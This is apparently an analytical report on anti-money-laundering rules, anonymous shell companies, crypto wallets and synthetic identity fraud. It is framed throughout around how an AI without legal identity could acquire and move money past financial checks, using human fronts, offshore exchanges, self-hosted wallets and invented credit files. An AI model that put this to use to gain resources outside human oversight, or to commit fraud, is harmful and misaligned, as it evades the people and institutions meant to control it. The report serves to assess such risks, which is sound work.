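The rules require the least for small payments, for firms in countries that barely enforce the requirements, and for cryptocurrency wallets that no firm runs. An AI with no legal identity gains most from these wallets and from lightly supervised exchanges, because it can sometimes use them without a human's help. Exemptions for small payments mostly mean that a human helper has to answer fewer questions.

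### Cash reports and structuring

The US Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in the early 1970s and has never raised it. If the threshold had kept up with prices, it would now be above $70,000. Inflation has therefore made the rule stricter, because banks must now report many payments whose 1970s equivalents would have been far below the threshold.

The Treasury is considering higher thresholds, which would reverse some of this. Near the Mexican border, however, the government has lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses. Certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, a category that includes money transmitters and cheque cashers, must report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

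From July 2027, businesses in the EU may not accept more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, and firms with anti-money-laundering duties will have to identify anyone who makes a one-off cash payment of €3,000 or more.

People could avoid a report triggered by a fixed threshold by splitting a deposit into smaller ones, so US law makes this an offence, known as structuring. It carries up to five years in prison, even if the money came from a legal source. To detect structuring, banks must add together the cash that they know one person has paid in on the same day, and their software looks for series of deposits that make little sense except as a way to stay below the threshold. Since 2019, however, the IRS may seize structured funds only if they came from crime or if someone split them to hide another offence.

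The thresholds for electronic payments matter more to an AI that earns and spends its money online.

### Names on transfers

A US bank or payment firm that transfers less than $3,000 doesn't have to pass the sender's details to the next firm in the chain. For transfers of $3,000 or more, the Travel Rule requires it to pass on the sender's name and other details, so that the receiving firm, and later an investigator, can see where the money came from.

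In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the record-keeping threshold to $250 for payments that cross the US border. They withdrew the proposal in November 2026. FinCEN separately dropped a matching change to the Travel Rule, so both thresholds stay at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the plan would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. However, FinCEN has maintained since 2019 that the existing rule already covers exchanges.

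Inflation has made this threshold stricter too. The $3,000 figure has not changed since 1995 and is now worth $1,359 in 1995 money (Gayed 2026, *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*). The threshold is still high by international standards. FATF's is 1,000 dollars or euros, and EU law requires the information on cryptocurrency transfers of any size.

A high threshold would make an AI's payments slower to trace. If a dozen clients each sent the AI a few hundred dollars a month, the receiving bank might know little about them, and the police would have to ask each client's bank for a name. The threshold would not help the AI get an account, since the sending firm has to identify its own customer whatever the amount.

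### Accounts with lighter checks

Simplified due diligence lets a firm do less when the customer or product carries little risk. The firm may ask fewer questions about what the account is for, update its records less often, or verify the customer's identity after the account opens. It must still find out who the customer is. Regulators allow this partly because strict checks shut out poor people, who often have no passport or proof of address.

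India's "small accounts" are one such exemption. A person without official papers can open one with a photograph and a signature, but a bank officer must watch them sign. The account can receive no more than 100,000 rupees a year, a little over $1,000, and it normally lapses after 12 months unless the holder has applied for official papers. Because the applicant must sign in person, an AI would find this check no easier to pass than an ordinary one.

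A few products require no identification. The EU's older directive lets countries exempt prepaid cards that hold up to €150, although the exemption does not cover online payments above €50. The new regulation keeps a narrower exemption for cards that users cannot reload or exchange for cash or cryptocurrency. An AI could in principle use such a card without a human, but it could not store much money on one.

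### How far could small accounts add up?

The table shows how many accounts an AI would need to handle €100,000 a year if it used only one type of account. The last row uses the small translation company from earlier, whose account looked ordinary at €3,000 a month.

| Account | What the holder must show | Limit | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt EU prepaid card | Nothing | €150 in total | 667 |
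| Indian small account | A photograph and a signature made in person | About €1,000 a year | 100 |
| Ordinary business account | The company's details and its owner's identity | About €3,000 a month before it looks unusual | 3 |

Three people who each pass a full check are therefore more useful to an AI than 667 cards that require no check. Legislators set the limits low because the checks are light, so the exemptions are little help to anyone who wants to build up a large sum.

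Large numbers of accounts are also easier to connect. Two accounts might share a device, a phone number or an unusual set of payees, and every new account creates a possible link with each of the others. With *n* accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a firm has a chance *q* of linking any one pair, and the pairs are independent, then:

chance of finding at least one link = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

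If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of linking at least two accounts is 0.3% for three accounts, 35% for thirty and 99% for a hundred. Cards with no name would leave less to compare, but even if *q* were a hundred times smaller, a firm that saw all 667 cards would have an 89% chance of linking at least two. These values of *q* are invented, and linking two accounts might not expose the rest. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so a method that works for three accounts could fail for a hundred.

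The calculation assumes that one firm sees every account. If ten banks each held ten of the hundred accounts and shared no information, the chance would fall from 99% to 36%. US banks rarely cite shared information in their reports, so the lower figure may be more realistic. The seller who finally receives the money may see more than any of the banks. A server company, for example, would notice if 667 cards paid for one customer's machines.

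A business that already has an account can open more with fewer checks. On 19 November 2026, FinCEN proposed making permanent its February decision to end repeat ownership checks. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the proposal covers 14,554 institutions, where FinCEN estimates that companies and other legal entities open about 5.46 million accounts each year. The change would spare honest businesses much paperwork, but banks would lose one chance to notice that an owner had disappeared. They would still know that all the accounts belonged to one customer.

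### Countries with weak controls

FATF rates a country's laws separately from the results they achieve. In a 2022 review of 120 countries, it found that about three-quarters had adequate laws, but 97% had only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other firms prevented laundering in practice. The current round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more weight on results, according to FATF (2025). The Basel Institute on Governance's yearly Basel AML Index combines FATF's evaluations with data on corruption and secrecy to measure how vulnerable a country is to laundering. It does not estimate how much laundering takes place there.

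FATF's grey list is for countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have promised to fix them by agreed dates (FATF, 2026). Its black list is for countries it considers high-risk. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and enhanced checks on customers and payments linked to Myanmar, the article reports.

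Grey-listing has a smaller direct effect. FATF does not ask firms to apply enhanced checks to grey-listed countries, and the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) only encourages firms to take those countries' risks into account. A bank can therefore treat a customer from a grey-listed country much like any other customer.

Countries often leave the FATF grey list after reforms. Monaco joined it in June 2024 and, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), had substantially completed its action plan by October 2026. FATF removed Monaco later that month, together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF put it on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026). In June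 2026, FATF had removed Algeria and Namibia but added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026).

Reforms do not always last. Papua New Guinea came off FATF's grey list in 2016, but *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) includes it again.

These cases cannot show that listing caused the reforms, because some of the countries might have acted anyway. Statistical studies offer better evidence. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would give governments a reason to act. But Morse measured whether countries passed laws, and FATF's ratings suggest that passing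 a law is much easier than getting banks to follow it well.

### How strict standards travel

A lax bank abroad would be less useful to an AI than it seems, because most of what the AI would want to buy is sold in countries with stricter banks. Suppose a bank in a grey-listed country opens an account for an AI's human front and asks very few questions. To pay an American server company in dollars, the bank normally needs a *correspondent bank*, a US bank that holds an account for it and makes payments on its behalf.

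The correspondent bank must assess the foreign bank's controls, screen the payments and report any that look suspicious. It can also ask who a particular customer is. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can close the foreign bank's account, which would stop all of that bank's customers from getting dollars through this correspondent. A small bank that depends on one or two correspondents has good reason to apply their standards to its own customers, even if its own government would never check.

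A correspondent bank sees a name and an amount on each payment and has to trust the foreign bank for most other information, as Danske's US correspondents did. Correspondents are therefore better at catching a bank with a bad reputation than a single customer with a false story. An AI's modest payments would look like thousands of others.

The US government can also order banks to cut off a foreign firm. In October 2025 it did this to the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that had laundered at least $4 billion for online fraudsters, North Korean hackers and others. Huione had been laundering money since at least August 2021, more than four years before the order.

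### Cryptocurrency rules on paper

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate across borders without correspondent banks, so weak supervision in one country matters more to other countries. FATF (2026) surveyed how countries apply its rules to exchanges and similar firms, and 147 of the 205 jurisdictions in its global network replied. It did not ask every country every question. The right-hand column below is based on FATF's assumption that the 58 jurisdictions that did not reply have made no progress.

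| Step | Countries | Share of those asked | Share of all 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require exchanges to register or hold a licence | 95 | 73% | 46% |
| Have licensed or registered at least one | 76 | 58% | 37% |
| Have passed a Travel Rule law for cryptocurrency | 91 | 83% | 44% |
| Have taken any action under that law | 36 | 40% | 18% |

The last column makes countries look slightly worse than they are, because it also counts those that ban exchanges and so have none to license. Even so, fewer than one country in five has acted against an exchange for failing to pass on a sender's details. FATF says in its summary that "almost half" of the countries with a Travel Rule law have yet to enforce it, but its detailed figures are 55 out of 91, or 60%.

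Some of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from fewer countries answering FATF's questions. FATF reports that the share of countries that had assessed the risks of cryptocurrency rose from 76% in 2025 to 86% in 2026. The share rose because the number of countries answering that question fell from 163 to 145, while the number that had assessed the risks stayed at 124. The number of countries with Travel Rule laws did increase, from 85 to 91.

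The countries also supplied these answers themselves. Assessors who examined 149 countries found one fully compliant with the cryptocurrency standard, 51 largely compliant, and 97 with moderate or severe shortcomings. Only 59 of the 149 had satisfactory licensing requirements.

The share of countries that ban some or all cryptocurrency business rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban can be a weaker control than a licence, because when an exchange operates illegally, no supervisor inspects its identity checks. Of the 21 countries with a complete ban, 16 said they had acted against illegal operators.

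Offshore exchanges, which serve customers in countries where they have no presence, matter most here. According to FATF, some lower their identity requirements to attract customers, and others encourage customers to give false information. Anyone with an internet connection can reach them, so an AI could choose whichever one has the weakest identity checks. About 38% of countries with licensing rules require at least some offshore exchanges to get a licence, but a regulator cannot easily punish a firm that has no office or staff in its country.

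Such an exchange would still be a poor place for an AI to keep savings. The exchange could refuse to return the money, and the AI could not sue. Better-run exchanges may reject transfers from the exchange, because FATF wants them to apply enhanced checks to offshore exchanges and end the riskier relationships. The offshore exchange might also have to start identifying its customers, as Binance and OKX did.

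### What changes in Europe in 2027

The EU's new anti-money-laundering package aims to reduce weak enforcement inside Europe. A single rulebook will stop firms from looking for the member state with the weakest rules, but they could still look for the most relaxed supervisor. A new EU body, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), began work on 1 July 2025 and will coordinate national supervisors so that they apply the rules consistently, as described in P+P Pöllath + Partners' *The new EU Anti-Money Laundering Package* (2026). From 2028, AMLA will also directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest cross-border financial groups.

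This might have helped at Danske, because one supervisor could have questioned both the Estonian branch and the head office. But AMLA will supervise most firms only indirectly, through national authorities, so those authorities will still do most of the oversight of small payment companies with poor checks.

The regulation will also make more people count as beneficial owners. P+P Pöllath + Partners, a German law firm, compare it with current German law:

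- A stake of exactly 25% will be enough, where German law requires more than 25%. The European Commission may lower the line to 15% for riskier types of company.
- A right to 25% of the profits will count, even if the person holds no shares.
- Indirect stakes will count without control of the company in between. Someone who owns 40% of a parent company that owns 70% of a subsidiary has 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of the subsidiary. German law ignores that person today, because 40% does not normally give control of the parent.

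The strictest changes concern foundations. A foundation is a legal person without owners, so it resembles the memberless company that Bayern proposed, but European law has long recognised foundations. Under the regulation, a foundation's beneficial owners will include its founder, every member of its management and supervisory boards, its beneficiaries and anyone else who controls it. If the foundation holds a stake in a company, these people will also be the company's beneficial owners. They must also supply more details for official registers, such as a full home address and the number of an identity document.

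An AI operating through a European foundation would therefore leave a longer list of names than one operating through an ordinary company with a single owner, but the people listed would not necessarily run anything. The package makes it harder to hide the humans behind a company, which matters less when those humans are real but passive.

### Wallets without a customer

No firm runs a self-hosted wallet, so nobody checks who is using it. Software can generate the pair of cryptographic keys a wallet needs in a moment, and one user can have any number of pairs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet. The test was part of METR's work on whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources.

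Authorities generally cannot freeze a Bitcoin account or halt a Bitcoin payment, and they regain control mainly where people exchange bitcoin for ordinary money, goods or services. Marino and Juels make this claim about all blockchains, but it is wrong for many stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Many issuers can block any wallet that holds their coins. FATF reports that one froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Huione Group. The group later launched its own stablecoin and marketed it as impossible to freeze. An AI could also avoid freezes with such a coin, but few sellers would want it.

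An issuer has to suspect a wallet before freezing it. Blockchains are public, so investigators can follow coins from a theft through many wallets, but they would have no reason to start tracing honest payments from ordinary clients. If an issuer did freeze an AI's wallet, the AI could not contest the decision, just as it could not at a bank.

Checks resume when the money reaches an exchange, which must identify the customer who wants to sell. Before an EU exchange handles a transfer of more than €1,000 between a customer's account and a self-hosted wallet, it must also assess whether the customer controls the wallet. From July 2027, EU exchanges may not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins that hide who paid whom. To get euros, an AI would therefore need a person with an account, as it would at a bank.

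An AI could also avoid exchanges and spend its cryptocurrency directly. It could easily swap one coin for another through *decentralised finance* services, which run on software that may have no identifiable operator. Four of the 142 countries that answered FATF's question require such services to hold a licence or register, and only two have ever licensed or registered one. Most sellers do not have to identify their buyers, so if a server company accepted stablecoins straight from the AI's wallet, the AI could earn, save and buy computing power without an identity check. But many sellers prefer to use a payment processor, which may run its own checks.

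Nobody knows how much money moves directly between self-hosted wallets. FATF has tried to measure it, but blockchain analysis companies gave figures that differed too much for FATF to publish a reliable total. Of the 66 countries that rated the risk of these payments, 58 called it high. Yet only 31 of 133 countries collect data on them.

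## How easily can someone form a company without saying who they are?

Forming a company anonymously is fairly easy, if email experiments are a good guide. When researchers wrote to thousands of firms that sell companies, 22% of those that replied asked for no identification. A company can own property and make contracts, which an AI cannot do in its own name. But a company is much less useful without a bank account, and banks ask for more identification.

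### One professor and 54 firms

In 2009, the political scientist Jason Sharman tested whether he could buy access to the financial system without proving who he was. He recalls in Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* that he approached 54 firms that offered to form shell companies and open accounts for them. These firms, known as corporate service providers, file the paperwork, pay the government's fee and often supply a nominee director.

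Sharman published the results in 2010. Forty-five firms offered him a company, and 17 of them asked only for a credit card and a postal address. These made up 13 of the 17 firms that replied from rich countries, compared with 4 of the 28 that replied from tax havens. One English company cost him £515.95, and the forms took 45 minutes to fill in.

Sharman then asked the 17 undemanding firms for a bank account, and 12 of them insisted on certified identity documents. A firm in Wyoming offered to get the company's tax number with an employee's own Social Security number, but the state changed its law before he could accept. He opened an account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest US banks, using an uncertified scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. A Cypriot bank with a reputation for being relaxed was much stricter about his Seychelles company, requiring a certified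 passport copy, a bank reference, a utility bill and a long questionnaire.

Sharman also opened accounts at a bank that claimed to have a Somali licence. The bank accepted every transfer he sent but never let him withdraw any money, which suggests that a bank that asks few questions may be a fraud.

### Thousands of emails from people who did not exist

Fifty-four firms are too few to support broad conclusions about the world, so Sharman ran a larger test with two other political scientists, Findley and Nielson. Their 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*, describes how they invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to cut his taxes, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. In most of the emails, the consultant asked which identity documents he would need. The consultants had names and email addresses but no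 passports, so their position was close to an AI's.

FATF expects the authorities to be able to find a company's beneficial owner. In many countries they can do so only if the provider kept a copy of the owner's documents. The researchers therefore counted a provider as fully compliant only if it demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID. In 48% of the replies, the provider asked for less identification than that, including the 22% of replies in which it asked for none.

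Many providers never replied, so the offers of a company with no identification came to 8.4% of emails in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate American one. Findley and colleagues turn these rates into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before getting such an offer:

1 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 12

If providers answer independently, the chance of at least one such offer after *n* emails is 1 − (1 − 0.084)^*n*, which is 65% after 12 emails and 99% after 50. Software can write 50 emails almost as easily as one. A rule that most providers follow is therefore a weak obstacle to anyone willing to keep asking.

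A customer had to approach an average of 25.2 providers in tax havens to get a nameless company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. American providers seldom replied to the emails, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) also found that providers in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

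Regulation probably explains much of this pattern. Rich countries spent years pressing tax havens to license and inspect their providers, while the United States and some others left their own unregulated. Some places, however, scored well because providers did not reply. In Utah, for example, no provider offered a company without identification, mainly because they refused or did not answer.

### What the customer's story changed

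The researchers also varied how suspicious the customer looked. Some customers were consultants from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, who worked in government procurement. Others were citizens of countries such as Yemen or Pakistan who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The ordinary customers came from countries such as Denmark and New Zealand.

A computer assigned the emails to providers at random, which spread strict and lax firms about evenly across the different emails. If one email got clearly different answers from another, the cause must be something in the email. A survey of real cases could not separate the effect of the customer from the effect of the firm, because real criminals choose their providers and presumably look for lax ones.

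The table gives results for the international sample as shares of all emails. The remaining providers asked for some identification but not certified copies.

| Email | No identification | Certified identification | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
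| Mentions FATF's rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties too | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Signs of corruption did not change the share of providers that asked for nothing, but they reduced the share that asked for certified documents. Findley and colleagues conclude that providers checked these customers less carefully, but most of the fall came from providers that did not reply. Among those that did, 34% asked the ordinary customer for certified documents and 33% asked the one who looked corrupt. This comparison is imperfect because the warning signs also affected which firms replied, so the firms being compared are no longer randomly divided between the two customers. The safest reading is that obvious signs of corruption led some firms not to reply and made few, if any, more thorough.

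Signs of terrorism had a larger effect, but one email in 18 still brought an offer with no identification.

Telling providers about FATF's rule changed little, so ignorance of it was not the main problem. But when the email mentioned that the IRS enforced disclosure, American firms' offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, perhaps because they know the IRS and have reason to fear it.

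The evidence that providers can be bribed is weaker than Findley and colleagues suggest. Customers who offered to pay extra for confidentiality were asked for certified documents less often, but they also received fewer offers to form a company without any identification. The difference in those offers could be due to chance. Still, if many providers had been willing to waive identification for extra money, these customers should have received more such offers.

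An AI would have no reason to pose as a procurement consultant from Uzbekistan, so the relevant figures are those for the ordinary customer. They were hardly better than the figures for the suspicious customers.

### What a reply does not prove

The researchers in this study received offers by email but did not buy any companies, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. A provider that asked for no documents in its email might still have asked for some before filing the papers. Sharman's earlier purchases show that at least some of these offers were genuine, but nobody knows what share.

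Providers also expect payment, usually by card. The card's issuer has normally identified someone, so investigators may be able to trace a company with no recorded owner through the payment that created it. An AI that wanted a company in order to open an account would already need an account to buy the company, unless it had some other way to pay.

If the firms that didn't reply were quietly turning away suspicious customers, the controls would be working better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent firms that had never answered a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. Over 90% ignored that too, so most probably never answer strangers. But the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the ordinary one, so some firms clearly were screening.

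### The same request to banks

In *Banking bad?*, the same team (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) later formed shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. They used real companies and their own names because lying to a bank can be a crime. Each company's country of registration signalled a type of risk: the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles for tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, and Pakistan for terrorism. In some emails they also demanded secrecy, and the revenue they stated ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

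*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft, reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The 116 scholars asked to predict the results expected banks to react to risk much more strongly than the banks did. A link with Pakistan or a demand for secrecy made banks more likely to refuse, but no more likely to ask for the owner's documents. The amount of money on offer made no significant difference.

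The published conclusions were milder than the draft's. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), based on the draft, reported that risk made "almost no difference" to banks. The abstract in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* calls banks "moderately responsive to risk" but adds that the effects were small.

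The researchers attribute this to bank staff following standard procedures rather than weighing up each customer. If they are right, a bank would rarely look harder at a person helping an AI if that person's passport was in order.

In about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, the bank did not specify that they had to be the owner's. The research assistant writing to the bank represented the company but did not own it, and the assistant's passport would apparently have been enough. These banks could have correctly verified the identity of the wrong person, as happens with a money mule. Some might have noticed the gap once they had a full application, but an exchange of emails cannot test that.

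### Ten years later

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the test on company providers, with about 5,400 new emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds:

| Outcome, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
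| Lesser identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A customer with no documents now had to approach about ten providers on average, down from eleven. Findley and colleagues put little weight on that difference, because they compiled a new list of providers for the second round and the industry had changed. The fall in demands for certified documents also looks worse than it is, because refusals rose by almost the same amount and the two together stayed at about 20% of emails. Some providers may have started turning strangers away instead of checking them, but there was still no visible improvement after a decade of new laws.

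Stricter laws seem to help a little. When Findley and colleagues compared the first round with a database of each country's rules, providers in countries with stricter laws tended to comply better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. Providers in the United States fell unusually far short of its laws. FATF's ratings were a worse guide to compliance than the laws were. In Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), Sharman reports almost no match between a country's rating on the relevant standard and what its providers did.

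Another experiment suggests that attention can matter more than law. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, wrote to providers under the names of six Russian officials, changing only the middle initial. The officials were under sanctions for their part in the case of Sergei Magnitsky, a lawyer who died in a Moscow prison, and a web search for any of the names would have shown this at once. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 4.2% of these emails to providers in countries with such sanctions brought an offer without proper identification of the owner, compared with 4.1% of emails using ordinary names. Only 236 emails in that comparison used a sanctioned name, so it could have missed a modest effect, but a working system should have produced a large effect.

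Three months after the invasion, providers were far less likely to reply to the sanctioned names, although the relevant law had not changed. Providers could evidently recognise a risky name once they had a reason to look. The front for an AI would probably have an unremarkable name, so this vigilance would not help much.

### Registers of owners

The main reform between the two rounds was the beneficial ownership register, an official list of the people who own or control each company. Britain opened one to the public in 2016. Companies had to declare their owners without having to provide proof, and Findley and colleagues found entries for Mr XXXXXX and Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The experiments cannot show whether registers help, because they measure only which documents a provider demands.

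Since November 2025, Britain has required new company directors and the people who control companies to verify their identity. Existing directors had to do so over the next 12 months. Every British company also needs at least one human director. An AI could therefore no longer form a British company under an invented name unless the false identity passed the check. But a person acting on its behalf could pass under their own name.

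In the European Union, the dispute has been over who can see the registers of company owners. EU law used to open them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that rule down as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy. Several countries soon closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive guarantees access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners. Banks and the authorities kept their access throughout, so the ruling mainly reduced the chance that an outsider would notice something odd about a company.

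The United States has dropped most of its requirement that companies report their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which would keep the reports in a database closed to the public. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. Companies began reporting in January 2024, while opponents challenged the law in court. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners.

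The exemption reopened much of the gap the law was meant to close. In the experiments, American providers were among the easiest to get an anonymous company from, and someone who forms a company in Delaware or Wyoming today doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it.

### The bank asks again

FinCEN's exemption did not change banks' duties, so a new corporate customer still has to tell its bank who owns and runs it. In Sharman's study, 17 firms would sell him a company without proof of identity, but only five would also arrange a bank account without certified documents. His name was not in the Nevada company's incorporation papers, but the bank had a copy of his driving licence.

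An AI that already has a willing helper gains little from an anonymous company, because the helper can legally form an ordinary one in a few minutes. Secrecy would mainly protect the helper, who can go to prison, and it might make helpers easier to recruit. The helper would lose that protection by giving the bank their name, and would keep it only if the bank accepted someone else's passport, as about a third of the banks that asked for documents seemed ready to do.

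A company without a bank account could still legally own the cryptocurrency in an AI's wallet. If a stablecoin issuer froze the coins, the company could in theory sue to recover them, which the AI could not do itself. But a person would have to instruct the company's lawyers and show authority to act for the company, and the issuer's lawyers would want to know who had given that person the authority.

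## How do invented people and borrowed accounts get through?

An invented person can pass an identity check if that person already appears in the records a bank consults. A borrowed account gets through because the bank checked its real holder before somebody else took control. Of the two, only an invented person could, in principle, let an AI do without a willing human. A borrowed account is usually quicker to get, but its user can lose it as soon as the bank or the holder objects.

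### How a credit file can make a person

American banks and lenders identify people largely by their Social Security numbers, although the government introduced the numbers in 1935 to track earnings. Until the government switched to random digits in 2011, a number showed roughly where and when it was issued, so a lender could notice one that didn't fit the applicant. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2020) lists this switch among the causes of synthetic identity fraud, along with the near-universal use of the numbers as identifiers.

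Credit agencies, which record how people repay their debts, can also make it easier for invented people to get through. A lender that asks an agency about an unknown applicant will usually find nothing and refuse the loan. But the enquiry itself creates a credit file, as the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* explains, so the next lender will find a record. According to the Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022), fraudsters keep applying until someone approves them, then build up a good credit history to qualify for higher limits. This can take months or years.

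At first, a credit agency's file on an invented person holds only what the applicant told an earlier lender, although it looks like independent evidence. A US bank may verify a new customer by comparing the application with such a file, so the problem affects bank accounts as well as loans.

Experts whom GAO brought together in 2017 warned that fraud detection often relies on victims coming forward. People whose identities are stolen often find out from an unexpected bill and complain. When an identity is invented, there may be no one to complain, or only someone who hasn't yet noticed that it uses their Social Security number. The experts thought banks would do better to search for links between accounts, such as a shared phone number.

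The lender loses money when the fraudster borrows as much as possible and stops paying, but it can easily mistake the loss for an ordinary bad debt. An AI that wanted an account only to hold its earnings would not cause that loss. A bank might still notice how little other information existed about the customer. FF News describes a product from the credit agency TransUnion that looks for "the absence of real-life attributes". The product probably also flags some recent immigrants and young adults, who are real people with few records.

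### How much of it is there?

Estimates of the annual cost of synthetic identity fraud in the United States differ by a factor of more than 100. One of the lowest comes from suspicious activity reports. Financial institutions filed about 3,000 on synthetic identities in 2021, covering $182 million of potential fraud, according to FinCEN figures in GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024). GAO considers this figure too low because lenders miss many cases and record others as credit losses.

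Estimates of the industry's losses are higher. The consultancy Auriemma put lenders' losses at $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of their credit losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019). Another estimate put losses at $20 billion in 2020, and the Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that many experts think even this is too low.

Mitek, which sells identity checks, and the research firm Datos Insights put the 2020 losses at only $1.8 billion. They project more than $3.1 billion for 2026, according to CFO Dive. Their estimate covers only unsecured credit, such as credit cards and personal loans, which may explain part of the gap. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* says the problem is growing by about 16% a year. If that refers to losses, it doesn't fit the study's figures,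 which rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, or about 10% a year.

The estimates also depend on who counts as an invented person. In one loan portfolio described by Security Magazine, 21.3% of the people who defaulted had manipulated some part of their identity, but wholly fabricated people made up only 6.1% of the bad debts. Auriemma's 20% is much closer to the first figure. If the same proportions applied to its $6 billion, invented people would account for about $1.7 billion (6 × 6.1 ÷ 21.3). The smaller number is the relevant one for an AI, because a man who changes a digit of his own Social Security number still has a face and a passport, which an AI does not.

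The Federal Reserve (2019) also cites a vendor's finding that traditional fraud models fail to flag 85 to 95% of suspected synthetic applicants. The vendor decided which applicants to count as suspected, so the finding needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with the other evidence that lenders recognise few of these cases.

The dollar figures are of limited use in judging the risk from an AI because they mostly measure loans that nobody repaid. They would not include an invented customer who saved money and paid every bill.

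### The Social Security check

In June 2020 the US Social Security Administration launched a service that can expose an invented person. With the applicant's consent, a bank sends the agency a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number. The agency answers "yes" if all three match its records and "no" if they don't, and adds a warning if the number's holder has died.

This test should reject a fabricated combination but will accept a stolen one. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification* acknowledges that a match does not prove that people are who they claim to be. The service may therefore lead some fraudsters to impersonate real people instead of inventing them. That would still help investigators, because a real person can report the fraud.

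Far fewer firms use the service than the agency expected. It had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for the 2021 financial year. By 2023 the service had 25 direct users, who made 76.8 million checks a year. Most of these users were intermediaries, and they checked applicants for about 946 financial institutions. That number is equivalent to about 6.5% of the 14,554 institutions that FinCEN's ownership rule covers. The two groups don't match exactly, though, and large lenders may account for many of the checks.

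Price was one reason. The law requires the agency to recover its costs from users, so when few firms signed up it raised its fees. A firm that made 7 million checks a year would have paid $276,500 under the 2019 prices and $4.5 million under the July 2023 prices. Supporters of the service warned of a "death spiral", Federal News Network reported. Use then fell by about a quarter, to 58 million checks in 2024.

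The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) cut the highest annual fee to $5.9 million, from $8.25 million in 2023, and projected 68 million checks a year. But several of the 16 industry participants GAO interviewed had already cut their use of the service because of higher fees, mainly by limiting it to higher-risk customers or products. An invented person who looked low-risk might therefore never face the check.

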